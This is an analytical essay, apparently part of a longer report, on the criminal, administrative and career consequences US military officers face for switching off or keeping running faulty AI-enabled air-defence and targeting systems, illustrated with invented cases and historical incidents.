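Misbehaviour before the enemy is a much graver charge and applies mainly to the needless shutdown. Whether someone is "before the enemy" depends on their tactical relation to it, not on distance. The manual's example is an anti-aircraft gun crew awaiting an air attack. The captain would almost certainly count as before the enemy. The colonel who suspended a targeting tool at a headquarters might not, unless her staff were supporting a current or imminent operation.

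Of the nine forms of misbehaviour in Article 99, the closest to a shutdown is endangering a command, unit, place or military property that the accused had a duty to defend. Intentional misconduct here does not include "a mere error in judgment". Neglect has no such express exception, but it requires a lapse that a reasonably careful person would have avoided, so a reasonable mistake should not count as neglect either. An unreasonable mistake could, and the maximum sentence would then be death, compared with eighteen months for negligent dereliction. A death sentence for a shutdown ordered in good faith is hardly conceivable, but an officer threatened with the charge could be persuaded to plead guilty to a lesser one.

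Another part of Article 99 punishes a person who "willfully fails to do his utmost" to engage or destroy enemy forces that he has a duty to fight. Putting launchers in standby because the software looks unreliable is not a refusal to fight. The captain would come much closer to refusing if he saw the real missile on radar and kept the launchers in standby anyway.

Article 99 does not deal directly with killing civilians in the air. The serious charge for the airliner is involuntary manslaughter, which requires culpable negligence. The accused must have been careless and also shown a culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. One of the manual's examples is holding target practice so that bullets fly towards an inhabited house within range. Negligent homicide, a lesser offence under Article 134, requires only simple negligence.

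The two false identifications are the captain's best evidence if he is tried for shutting the system down, because they make that decision look reasonable. They are also the prosecution's best evidence if he is tried over the loss of the airliner, because they make the loss foreseeable. He could answer that foreseeing some risk is not the same as disregarding it, particularly if he had assigned a second operator to the screen. He would be in serious trouble if he knew that airliners were crossing the area and had done nothing.

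Ordering someone else to act would not protect the captain from liability. Article 77, in the US Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024), makes a person a principal if he commands an offence or causes an act that would be punishable if he performed it directly. The article's wording does not seem to require the immediate actor to be guilty, so it might extend to acts an officer causes through a machine. The prosecutor would still have to prove the captain's own state of mind.

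### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable for certain crimes by their forces. The United States has not joined the court, but many of its allies have. The court also claims jurisdiction over crimes that citizens of non-member countries commit on members' territory.

Article 28 requires that forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction because he failed to control them properly. He must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

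The captain who left his battery on would probably not meet that test. His software is not a subordinate, and command responsibility also requires an underlying crime. A machine cannot form the guilty intent that a crime requires, according to Rethinking SLIC, a site on international criminal law. His crew had no such intent either, because they did not know the target was an airliner. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines the more basic question of whether the "actions" of an intelligent weapon can count as acts in law.

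The captain's failure to switch the system off could meet Article 28 if someone under his command was using it to commit a crime. Suppose his operator sees that the battery is targeting airliners and lets it continue because she wants to frighten civilian traffic out of the area. She may be committing a war crime. If the captain knew, or should have known, and had time to put the launchers in standby but did not, he failed to take a reasonable measure within his power.

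Oddly, this means a commander can be guilty under Article 28 for negligently failing to notice that a subordinate was committing a crime, but not for negligently failing to notice that a machine was about to make the same attack by mistake.

A prosecutor could instead accuse the captain of committing the war crime himself, but Article 30 of the statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues, citing the court's Katanga case, that this excludes a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk. From two false identifications, the captain could tell that a third was possible, but not that the battery would destroy an airliner in the ordinary course of events.

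National courts may have more room to prosecute. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". Under the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, that word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A country that followed this interpretation could prosecute a commander who had seen the battery fire on civilian aircraft and did not care whether it happened again.

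A further problem is that the captain did not act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the rules on unlawful attacks describe positive acts, so it is unclear whether they cover an operator who fails to stop an attack. Many legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, asks whether that doctrine could apply to someone who fails to suspend an attack by an autonomous weapon.

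A plausible source for the duty is the First Additional Protocol, which requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. However, the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, and timing makes the doctrine difficult to apply to air defence. The captain had time to act at ten o'clock, before there was any attack to suspend. By the time there was one, at 10.40, he had only seconds and no reason to think that the target was civilian. The doctrine would fit better if an operator had watched a drone circle a village for an hour and select houses as targets.

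International criminal law barely applies to the needless shutdown. The eleven soldiers died in an enemy attack, and leaving one's own troops poorly defended is not a war crime.

### Civilian officials, programme managers and contractors

Unlike most civilian officials, the captain can go to prison for doing his job carelessly. Federal law has no general crime of negligence in government work, so a civilian technology official who wrongly blocks a system, or wrongly leaves it running, is more likely to be dismissed or face another administrative penalty than to be tried.

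Some civilians near the fighting are exceptions. During a declared war or a contingency operation, the military code can apply to civilians who accompany the forces in the field. According to the manual, a civilian who is subject to the code and under an officer's command can be guilty of wilful disobedience. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act also allows federal courts to try civilian employees and contractors for serious crimes committed overseas, including manslaughter. A civilian technician who worked beside the captain's battery and ignored an obvious fault might therefore face charges that an official in Washington would not.

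The Rome Statute also treats civilian superiors more leniently than commanders. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, not if he merely should have known. The crimes must also concern activities within his effective responsibility and control. A US defence secretary might not benefit from this, because he gives orders to combatant commanders and a court could decide that he was effectively acting as a military commander.

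Programme managers may be officers or civilians, and the charges they could face differ greatly. Suppose three other batteries had reported false identifications to the office that manages the captain's software, and the manager had passed on none of the reports. A prosecutor could consider a charge of negligent dereliction if she is an Army officer, but that charge is normally unavailable against a civilian. Either could be prosecuted for knowingly certifying tests that never took place, because false official statements are crimes under both military and civilian law. An honest but poor decision to leave the software in service would be much harder to prosecute. Many people would have made decisions between hers and the loss of the airliner.

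*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a similar blind spot. When something goes wrong, according to the paper, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the "integrators", who fit an AI system into an organisation and mediate between its developers and its users. The paper covers AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, not air defence, and does not examine criminal liability. But it gives integrators a part in planning for emergency shutdowns, and a programme manager who never made such a plan may have contributed more to the airliner's loss than the captain did.

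A contractor's main risk is financial. The government can withhold payment, terminate the contract or sue for fraud if a company knowingly hid a defect. Victims have a harder time holding a contractor liable, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a good reason to report a fault.

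It does not give the company a right to switch anything off, and the White House memorandum is meant to rule out such a right. An engineer who remotely shut down the captain's battery could put her employer in breach of contract even if her diagnosis was correct.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people who died when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. *Koohi* may no longer be a safe guide for suppliers, because in November 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about the limits of contractors' protection in war zones.

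Individual officials have stronger protection from lawsuits. The families of the airliner's passengers generally could not sue the captain personally for negligence on duty, because federal law substitutes the government as the defendant. The soldiers' families would also be blocked by the *Feres* doctrine, which bars claims against the government for injuries that arise from military service.

Legal exposure therefore depends little on who knows most about a fault. Prosecutors can most easily charge the captain, who has seen only two errors, even though the supplier and the programme manager can see errors from every battery.

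### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper than missing statutes. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know the relevant facts and control the machine's behaviour. A conventional machine follows rules its maker wrote, so either the maker or the operator can meet that condition. A machine that learns can change its own rules as it works, so neither can fully predict or control what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do, and that society must either accept this or stop using them.

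Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise was that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers are poor candidates if they warned of the weapon's limits or designed it to make choices they could not foresee. The commander is also a poor candidate if the weapon selects its own targets, because he does not control that choice. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is unethical.

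Many current writers still accept some version of the gap. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* finds a serious one in international criminal law. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims have no clear route to a remedy if nobody can establish who made the decision to kill or how.

The power to shut a system down weakens the premise about control. The captain could not have predicted that the software would misidentify that particular airliner, but he knew it had made two serious mistakes in one evening and could have stopped it with a single order. We would also hold a driver responsible for a crash if he kept going after his brakes had failed twice, even if he could not have predicted where he would crash. The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing when the airliner is the software's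 first mistake and nobody has had any warning. The premise about learning is also weaker than it looks, because a military can freeze a model before fielding it so that it does not learn in use. A frozen model can still surprise its users, but engineers can test the version that will be used in combat.

Military lawyers who reject the gap argue more broadly that commanders are always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and tactics their forces use, including AI. Commanders answer to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions. On this view, whether the machine had intentions is irrelevant, because no weapon has ever had them.

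Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, defends a similar position. He compares AI to a warship's crew that causes a collision while the commanding officer is asleep. The Navy still relieves her, because delegating a task does not delegate responsibility for it. He thinks any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility moves to the people who authorised it and set its limits. Filler also recognises that declining to use AI can be wrong if it would reasonably have protected friendly forces or reduced harm to civilians. That applies directly to the eleven soldiers, so the captain cannot assume that turning the battery off was the morally safe choice.

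The reply shows that somebody will have to explain what happened, but not that this person deserves punishment or could be convicted in a criminal court. The Navy captain who was asleep during the collision loses her command, but she does not go to prison for something she neither caused nor could have prevented. Sparrow was asking who could justly bear responsibility for the deaths, and automatically selecting the commander does not settle that question. It also does little for the passengers' families, who may still receive no compensation after the captain loses his post.

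The objection to automatic accountability is that it can be unfair to the commander. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who receives an AI-generated target at 2.47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. An ally supplied the model, and the officer has never met the analysts who worked on the target. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and his lawyer has thirty seconds to advise him. According to the essay, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify the standard he must meet. He improvises a procedure and the strike goes well, but with worse luck it might not have.

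Having a person approve each decision does not solve this problem. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is reassuring because it suggests that a person is accountable, but that it sets no minimum for how much that person must understand or control. The paper recommends that the Pentagon require meaningful human control, established at several stages of a system's development and use. Without it, the officer may take the blame for a system he barely controlled, becoming what researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

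The unfairness is real for an officer with ninety seconds to decide. The argument is weaker for the captain, who had forty minutes between his decision and the disaster and could have called for help. A fair rule would probably depend on what the officer knew, how long he had and whether the system gave him a practical way to check it. When there is no time to check, Filler is right that the responsibility belongs with the people who fielded the system. But many of them are civilians, contractors or programme managers, whom the criminal law seldom reaches.

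### Which error carries more legal risk

US military law punishes a needless shutdown more readily when the officer had been ordered to keep the system running, because the prosecutor has to prove only the order and the officer's deliberate refusal to follow it. Disobeying an order to shut down is just as easy to prove but should be less common, since air-defence units are meant to be ready. Article 99 also puts officers at more legal risk for shutting a system down than for leaving it on, because it punishes failures to defend one's own forces near the enemy but mostly does not cover mistakes that kill outsiders.

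Without an order, the captain's legal risks in the two cases are closer, and the airliner case may carry the greater one. Both cases depend on whether he took reasonable care, but the airliner adds a possible manslaughter charge with a ten-year maximum. The battery's logs would also show each earlier warning and the minute he saw it, which could count against him in the airliner case but would mostly help him in the needless shutdown.

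These predictions are based on the text of the law, and no public court-martial has tested them. Prosecutors have wide discretion, must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and may well decide not to prosecute either captain.

The published US rules discussed here do not settle several points that would matter greatly at such a trial. They do not set how many false identifications oblige a commander to stop a battery, or entitle him to refuse a system he cannot check. They also do not clearly require a programme manager to send him the error reports from other units before he decides. The manual allows a court to consider testimony from people who have held similar positions when it decides what duties an officer should have known about. The captain's trial could therefore depend on what other battery commanders say they would have done, and few of them may have used the same software.

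## How a decision enters an officer's record

Even if prosecutors never charge the captain who put his battery in standby, his career could end. The Army can investigate him, reprimand him, remove him from command and pass him over for promotion, all on less proof than a court would need.

### The command investigation

Army Regulation 15-6 governs most of the Army's administrative investigations. The Army revised it in June 2025, but the basic procedures appear in *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). In a preliminary inquiry, an officer finds out how serious a problem is and who witnessed it. In an administrative investigation, the most likely choice for the captain, one officer gathers evidence and writes a report. A board of officers is a formal hearing at which the person under scrutiny can have a lawyer and challenge the evidence.

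According to a U.S. Army guide for investigating officers, any commander can order an ordinary investigation, as can a principal staff officer or supervisor who is a major or above. After a death, the order normally comes from someone more senior, which for the eleven soldiers would be a general in command or an officer with the power to convene a general court-martial. Under the regulation, nobody who is likely to be a witness or has a stake in the outcome may appoint the investigator. A superior who had ordered the captain to keep his launchers ready should therefore leave the appointment to someone else.

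The investigator must support each finding by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the finding is more likely to be true than not. He might write that the captain put his launchers in standby at 10 pm, that technicians found no fault in the software and that a missile hit the barracks at 10.40 pm. All of this would be true, but a general who read only this would think badly of the captain. A fair report would also set out what the captain knew at 10 pm. The regulation tells investigators to consider the evidence on all sides and, where relevant, to examine wider problems such as training and doctrine. It also requires every investigation to have a legal adviser. The captain would want an engineer too, because few officers could interpret the software's logs.

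The captain has no right to a hearing merely because the findings may damage him. Before taking adverse action based on the investigation, a superior must normally give him the relevant findings and evidence and at least ten days to reply in writing. The 2016 edition gave majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels a further right to respond to adverse information about them in a report. That right would have covered the colonel who suspended the targeting tool, but not the captain, who is one rank too junior. The officer who approves the report can reject an unfair finding, and the regulation allows requests for reconsideration.

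The Navy and Marine Corps conduct command investigations under the Manual of the Judge Advocate General (JAGMAN). A commander appoints the investigator, who applies the same standard of proof. As the report goes up the chain of command, each superior adds an endorsement agreeing or disagreeing with it. If a ship's captain switched off an air-defence system, several increasingly senior officers could therefore judge that decision in writing.

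### Reprimand and relief

A general who thinks the captain acted badly can give him a memorandum of reprimand. The captain sees it first and may reply. The general then decides whether to keep it in a local file, which normally does not follow an officer to his next post, or to place it in the captain's permanent record. The memorandum need not mention AI. The general could write only that the captain failed to keep his battery ready and showed poor judgement. A search for military AI cases would miss that document even if it were public.

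An officer can ask an Army suitability board to remove a reprimand from his permanent record, but he must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is untrue or unjust. He can then apply to the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, a civilian panel that can change almost any entry. This can take years. One *Record of Proceedings* (2024) from the correction board concerns a reprimand from April 2020, which the board considered in April 2024. By then, an officer in the captain's position could have missed promotion. In another *Record of Proceedings* from the same board, an officer argued that he could not rebut the investigator's findings before they became final and that the investigator had left out critical evidence, including phone records. The captain could make the same complaint about missing evidence if the investigator ignored his radar logs.

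Relief for cause removes an officer from command because superiors have lost confidence in him. Army policy has long allowed it for poor judgement as well as misconduct, normally with a general's approval. The policy is in the U.S. Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026), whose current edition took effect on 15 April. It does not require an investigation, but if the general relies on a 15-6 investigation, he must give the captain the findings and a chance to reply before relieving him. Even if the investigator finds that the shutdown was reasonable, the general may still relieve the captain because he doubts that the captain should lead a battery.

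Public figures on relief from command are old and incomplete. In the early 2010s the Navy, which announces more of these decisions than the other services, relieved roughly 20 of its about 1,500 commanding officers a year, or between 1 and 2 per cent. The Associated Press reported in January 2013 that at least 30 per cent of the commanders the services had fired over the previous eight years were fired for sexually related offences. Relief therefore appears to be uncommon and often unrelated to operational decisions, but these figures do not show how often it follows a mistake with a weapon. No one regularly publishes figures on what happens to relieved commanders, though they usually move to a staff job, do not command again and retire without another promotion.

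The correction board cannot give the captain back his year in command even if it clears his file, and this matters because promotion boards look for command experience. One officer asked the Army Board for Correction of Military Records both to remove an unfavourable evaluation from 2021 and to credit him with service as a battalion commander, according to his *Record of Proceedings*.

### From evaluation to retirement

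If the general relieves the captain, his superiors must write a special evaluation report that gives the reason. The captain can add his comments before it enters his record. He can also ask for an inquiry by a higher commander or appeal through the Army's Evaluation Redress Program. Torii Station Legal Assistance's *Appealing Officer Evaluation Reports (OER), Non-Commissioned Officer Evaluation Reports (NCOER)* describes the program as a way to prevent or remedy injustices and breaches of regulation. An appeal is easier to win over a factual error than over a superior's judgement. If the report said the shutdown lasted six hours, the captain could use logs showing forty minutes to prove the error, but it would be much harder to prove that his superior was wrong to call the decision rash.

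An evaluation can also harm the captain without criticising him. A senior rater, the superior whose opinion usually counts most with promotion boards, can normally put fewer than half of the officers of a given rank in the top category. He could put the captain in the next category down and write a polite paragraph about his energy. The report would not mention the shutdown or make any accusation the captain could answer, but it could be enough to stop his promotion at a competitive board.

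Adverse information is a more formal entry that covers substantiated findings and other credible information reflecting clearly unacceptable conduct, integrity or judgement. A shutdown that was reasonable but proved unnecessary should not qualify, but much depends on whether the investigator wrote that the captain "made a reasonable decision on incomplete information" or that he "exercised poor judgement".

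The rule matters more now that promotion boards see more adverse information. Under a law that Congress passed for fiscal 2020, boards considering officers for promotion to major and above must see such information, as the U.S. Air Force's *All services including Department of the Air Force to furnish adverse information* explains. Army boards once saw only an officer's performance folder, and officials examined sensitive material later. Since June 2021, the boards have been able to see almost all substantiated adverse information and restricted files, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army officers to face more scrutiny as promotion boards gain access* (2021). The captain's next promotion would be to major, so this requirement would apply to him.

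Promotion boards deliberate in secret, so the captain would probably never learn whether he was passed over because of the shutdown. If two boards pass him over, he normally has to leave the Army unless he is close to retirement or the Army chooses to keep him. If a board relied on a serious error or lacked important information, the Army secretary can send his case to a special selection board. That board compares his corrected record with the records of officers the original board selected and officers it did not.

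The Army can also try to remove him sooner by ordering him to show cause for keeping his commission. A board of inquiry, usually three senior officers, hears the case, and he can have a lawyer. The shutdown would be presented to the board as substandard performance or misconduct, with the 15-6 report as the main exhibit. In January 2026 the U.S. Army's *Elimination of Department of the Army Ad Hoc Review Boards* (2026) removed a review by another group of officers between that board and the Army secretary's final decision, so cases now finish sooner but are checked for mistakes one fewer time.

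The Senate must confirm promotions to major and above. It usually approves long lists of officers together, although a senator can delay a list and the Senate Armed Services Committee can ask about an individual. The personnel rules have special provisions for adverse information that has attracted significant media attention or interests the committee. A shutdown followed by eleven deaths could meet both conditions. If the Senate refused to confirm the captain, he could not appeal the refusal to a records board and would need the department to defend him or nominate him again.

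The last decision concerns the rank at which an officer retires. Under section 1370 of Title 10 of the US Code, this is normally the highest rank in which he served satisfactorily, provided he held it for long enough. If the colonel retired soon after suspending her targeting tool, the Army could decide that her service as a colonel was unsatisfactory and retire her as a lieutenant colonel, which would reduce her pension for life. The shutdown would appear in the grade determination as one of the reasons. A single decision made in good faith would be a weak basis for lowering her rank, and she could submit evidence to the Army's grade review board and later ask the records board to restore it.

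### The 2025 reforms

In a speech to generals and admirals on 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth attacked a "zero-defect" culture in which officers "execute not to lose, instead of to win" (U.S. Army, *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*). He promised that honest mistakes would no longer define an entire career. An officer who ordered a needless shutdown in good faith could reasonably cite that promise.

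He issued eleven memos the same day. The collection, which opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), includes a one-page order to revise the adverse information policy within 45 days. Under the revision, adverse information must meet at least the preponderance of the evidence standard, and boards should not consider material more than ten years old, with narrow exceptions. Boards must also stop considering the same information at successive promotions "except as required by law". That exception could be large, because Congress requires boards to see adverse information.

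Another memo concerns special selection review boards, which examine adverse information that the original promotion board did not see. Where the law does not require such a board, each service may now use its own review process. An officer who has done nothing wrong may be promoted sooner as a result, but could find it harder to know what procedure to expect.

The memo on inspectors general gives officials seven duty days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and they must close it if it is not. They must complete command investigations within 30 days and send the subject an update every 14 days. Except in limited circumstances, an open investigation alone must not affect the officer's promotion, schooling or next assignment.

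The Army had already begun to make similar changes. Its revision of Regulation 15-6 took effect on 22 June 2025, according to Bracknell's *The Army's 'New' Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*. Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025) reports that the changes began with an April memo from Hegseth about discrimination and harassment complaints, but that the Army extended them to all administrative investigations. They would therefore apply to a complaint about a shutdown.

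Officials now make a credibility assessment before they open any inquiry. Under a definition the U.S. Army (2025) issued in May, the information must be attributable or corroborated and would have to lead a reasonable official to ask more questions. It must be more than speculation but need not yet meet the preponderance standard. The captain's case would pass easily because eleven soldiers are dead, but a rival's complaint that the colonel had suspended a targeting tool for no good reason might not pass.

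The Army has also relaxed its use of "flags", which block promotions, moves and awards while an investigation is open. Daniel Conway, a lawyer who represents service members, said in Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases* that an investigation can make a senior soldier "pretty much useless to the Army for half a year". Officials no longer flag anyone while assessing whether an accusation is credible. Under a later change, commanders can waive parts of a flag during an investigation, unless the case concerns a serious offence such as murder or sexual misconduct. Robert Capovilla, another defence lawyer, said in Task & Purpose's *Soldiers under misconduct investigation won’t see careers stall under new Army policy* that some of his clients proved their innocence only after a flag had made them uncompetitive for promotion.

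These reforms mostly help officers under suspicion and may do less for a subordinate who thinks an officer left a dangerous system running. Suppose a sergeant sends an anonymous note saying that her commander ignored repeated false identifications. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, warned Task & Purpose that anonymous complaints might no longer be enough to start an inquiry. An Army official replied that investigators can do little with a vague complaint if they cannot question its author. The sergeant could improve her chances by giving dates and track numbers that someone could check against the battery's logs.

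The time limits could also cause trouble in AI cases. The inspector general memo treats most complaints made more than a year after an event as non-credible unless there is compelling new evidence. Engineers may take longer than that to discover a fault in a model, though their discovery should count as new evidence. Thirty days may be too short for a command investigation that needs data from a supplier. An investigator who has to finish before the engineers do might report that the captain found no fault, even though nobody had yet looked for one properly.

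### What superiors are told to reward

Officers also look at what their leaders praise and promote. On 22 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, a test for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for one-star rank. The services have traditionally chosen generals based on their career records, including evaluations, commands and education (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*). The new test adds their result on a simulated military problem. Hegseth said, "The scenario only cares about operational decisions under pressure", according to a transcript in RedState's *New Pentagon Test* (2026).

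Each service has its own version of the promotion test. The Army combines a written test with a digital wargame, and Navy captains spend up to six hours on a written assessment and a wargame at the Naval War College. The Marine Corps uses an eight-hour remote evaluation on an AI-enabled platform, according to internal documents described in Anews' *Pentagon chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026).

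The colonel with the doubled target list would be eligible for this test. A scenario in which a targeting tool began to fail would show whether she could recognise the problem and keep working without it. But if the software in the scenarios is always reliable, she could score highly by trusting it completely. The public descriptions do not indicate which kind of scenario the services use, or how much a good result would offset an old adverse finding.

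Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gives superiors a clearer signal. It directs the department to adopt AI much faster, aims to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a process for removing bureaucratic barriers. Its central claim about risk is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not always behave as its users intend. A serious argument for this is that an enemy with faster software might kill soldiers whom a cautious Pentagon had left without it. But the claim is about how fast a whole department adopts AI, so it does not imply that a particular battery should stay on after misidentifying two friendly planes.

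Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the memo requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates defences against small drones. Each obstacle to approval must have a deadline and someone responsible for it, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests show low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim approval while they finish the longer-term documents.

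Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mainly concerned which lawyers handle reviews.

The memo covers approvals, not shutdowns, and the department says it does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations. A commander who switched off a working system would not have to send the task force a signed explanation under this memo. The memo also does not instruct officials to ignore danger, since a system counts as a success only when operators can use it lawfully and safely. However, an official who refuses a request leaves a signed explanation that others can later criticise, while the reported rules require no equivalent from an official who approves one.

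A superior applying the same reasoning would ask what risk the captain created by leaving the base undefended for forty minutes. That is fair as long as the superior also asks about the risk of leaving the battery on. If the captain had written down both risks at ten o'clock, the investigator would have to address his reasoning as well as the result.

### Dismissals of senior officers

The captain has several chances to reply within the personnel system, but recent dismissals show that senior officers can lose their posts without any public finding to answer. By September 2026, Trump or Hegseth had fired or pushed into retirement more than two dozen military leaders, including Gen. Randy George, the Army's top officer, according to Boston 25 News' *Hegseth confirms that the US military will cut 20% of its generals*. Hegseth also ordered the services to cut 20 per cent of their roughly 800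 general and admiral positions by 1 January 2027.

The department says the cuts remove unnecessary layers of command. "I call it accountability and long overdue," Hegseth said. He describes the changed force as merit-based and "color-blind", and says recruitment and retention have risen, including among women and minorities.

Critics think Hegseth is removing capable officers for political reasons. WBOI's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) reports that many of the notable firings were of Black or female officers with excellent records, and that Hegseth has intervened in promotion boards, effectively ending some careers. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, called the cuts a purge. Republican Senator Susan Collins described the firings and blocked promotions as "deeply troubling". Senator Mike Rounds, also a Republican,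 said that cutting an excess of senior officers might be justified but that he wanted to see the reasoning first.

The critics are right that the department has explained too little for outsiders to judge individual cases. Even if reducing the number of positions could be sensible, it would not explain why a particular general had to go. Boston 25 News links most of the firings to a belief that the officers supported diversity programmes. None of the firings has a known connection with switching off an AI system, so they provide little direct evidence of how the Army would treat the captain or the colonel. They show that a good record may not protect a senior officer who has lost political support. The correction boards could do little for such an officer, because a dismissal without stated reasons may leave no false entry to correct.

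### Whistleblower protection

Section 1034 of Title 10 bars superiors from punishing service members for lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general. It also protects service members who tell their chain of command, or certain other officials, about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A bad evaluation, a transfer or a retaliatory investigation can each be an unlawful reprisal.

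Suppose the colonel writes to her general that the tool may be listing civilian buildings, and then suspends it. Her message is probably protected, but the suspension is not, as under the HALO Act. If the general relieves her the next day, he can say he objected to losing the tool, not to the warning. An inspector general would then have to work out his real motive. The colonel would have a stronger case if the general had tolerated similar pauses by officers who had not sent a warning.

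The captain might have less protection. A report that software has misidentified two planes describes a malfunction, not necessarily a breach of law or gross mismanagement. He would have to argue that the report revealed a specific danger to public safety, which would be easier if he had mentioned civilian airliners in the area. Section 1034 would not excuse him from obeying a lawful order to keep the launchers ready.

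A service member who suffers a reprisal normally has a year to complain to an inspector general. If the complaint succeeds, the service secretary can order a remedy, and the records board can correct an evaluation or remove a reprimand. The member can ask the defence secretary to review the outcome but generally cannot sue the superior for damages.

Finley and Toropin report in *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials speak with Congress* that in October 2025 Hegseth and his deputy ordered Pentagon officials to get permission from the legislative affairs office before communicating with Congress. The memo cannot override section 1034, but it could leave an officer unsure whether her letter about a dangerous tool was a personal disclosure or official business that needed permission.

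Civilian officials have different protections. Most career employees can challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board and complain of reprisal to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. The law also protects a civilian who refuses an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation. For example, if a programme manager refuses to restore software whose security authorisation has expired, and restoring it would break a binding rule, she has a defence against reprisal that section 1034 does not give an officer.

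Some civilians may lose much of this protection. In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a policy for Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff in posts that influence policy. The department was then waiting for the president to move positions into it. Employees in the category lose the usual procedures for contesting dismissal and cannot take reprisal complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. The department's policy still forbids reprisals against them, including for refusing an unlawful order, but they must complain through an internal process that the policy requires the department's general counsel to create. In July the department issued a formal directive, *DTM 26-002* (Department of War, 2026), setting out prohibited personnel practices.

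The department had already made it easier to remove civilians more generally. One of the September 2025 memos called for larger rewards for the best employees and more guidance on dismissing underperforming ones. NOTUS reported that, according to a defence civilian who spoke to The Washington Post, a related memo from the under secretary for personnel made managers' assessments of civilian employees more subjective.

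An official who blocks an AI tool from a network could be especially exposed. If the Army placed a technology officer's job in the new category and then dismissed her for blocking a chatbot that its leaders wanted, she would have to complain to the department that dismissed her. She might show that she had reported a security danger and that the policy protected her report. As with the colonel, her managers could answer that they dismissed her for blocking the tool, not for reporting the danger.

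## What happened to officers in earlier cases

The captain with the air-defence battery and the colonel with the targeting tool are invented, but officers have faced similar choices with older machines since at least the 1980s. None of the people in these earlier cases switched off a modern AI system. Some left an automated defence unready and lost people to an attack. Others misjudged what was in the air and fired on the wrong aircraft. In two cases someone disbelieved a machine's output and was right.

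| Case | What happened | Deaths | Known result for those involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | A computer reported five US missiles, and the duty officer correctly called it a false alarm | 0 | Reprimand over an incomplete log, and no reward |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Iraqi missiles hit a US frigate whose anti-missile gun was in standby | 37 | Reprimands for the captain and another officer, who both left the Navy |
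| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | A cruiser's crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | 290 | No punishment; the captain received a medal and another command |
| Patriot and British Tornado, March 2003 | Software classified an allied jet as a missile, and the crew fired | 2 | No publicly known punishment |
| Patriot and US Navy F-18, April 2003 | Launchers came out of standby to meet a missile that did not exist | 1 | No publicly known punishment |
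| INS *Hanit*, 2006 | A Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli corvette whose missile defences were off | 4 | Internal discipline, and no publicly known criminal trial |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator of a misaligned Iranian battery fired on an airliner without permission | 176 | Prison sentences for ten people |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A cruiser with degraded systems fired on two US jets | 0 | No publicly known punishment |
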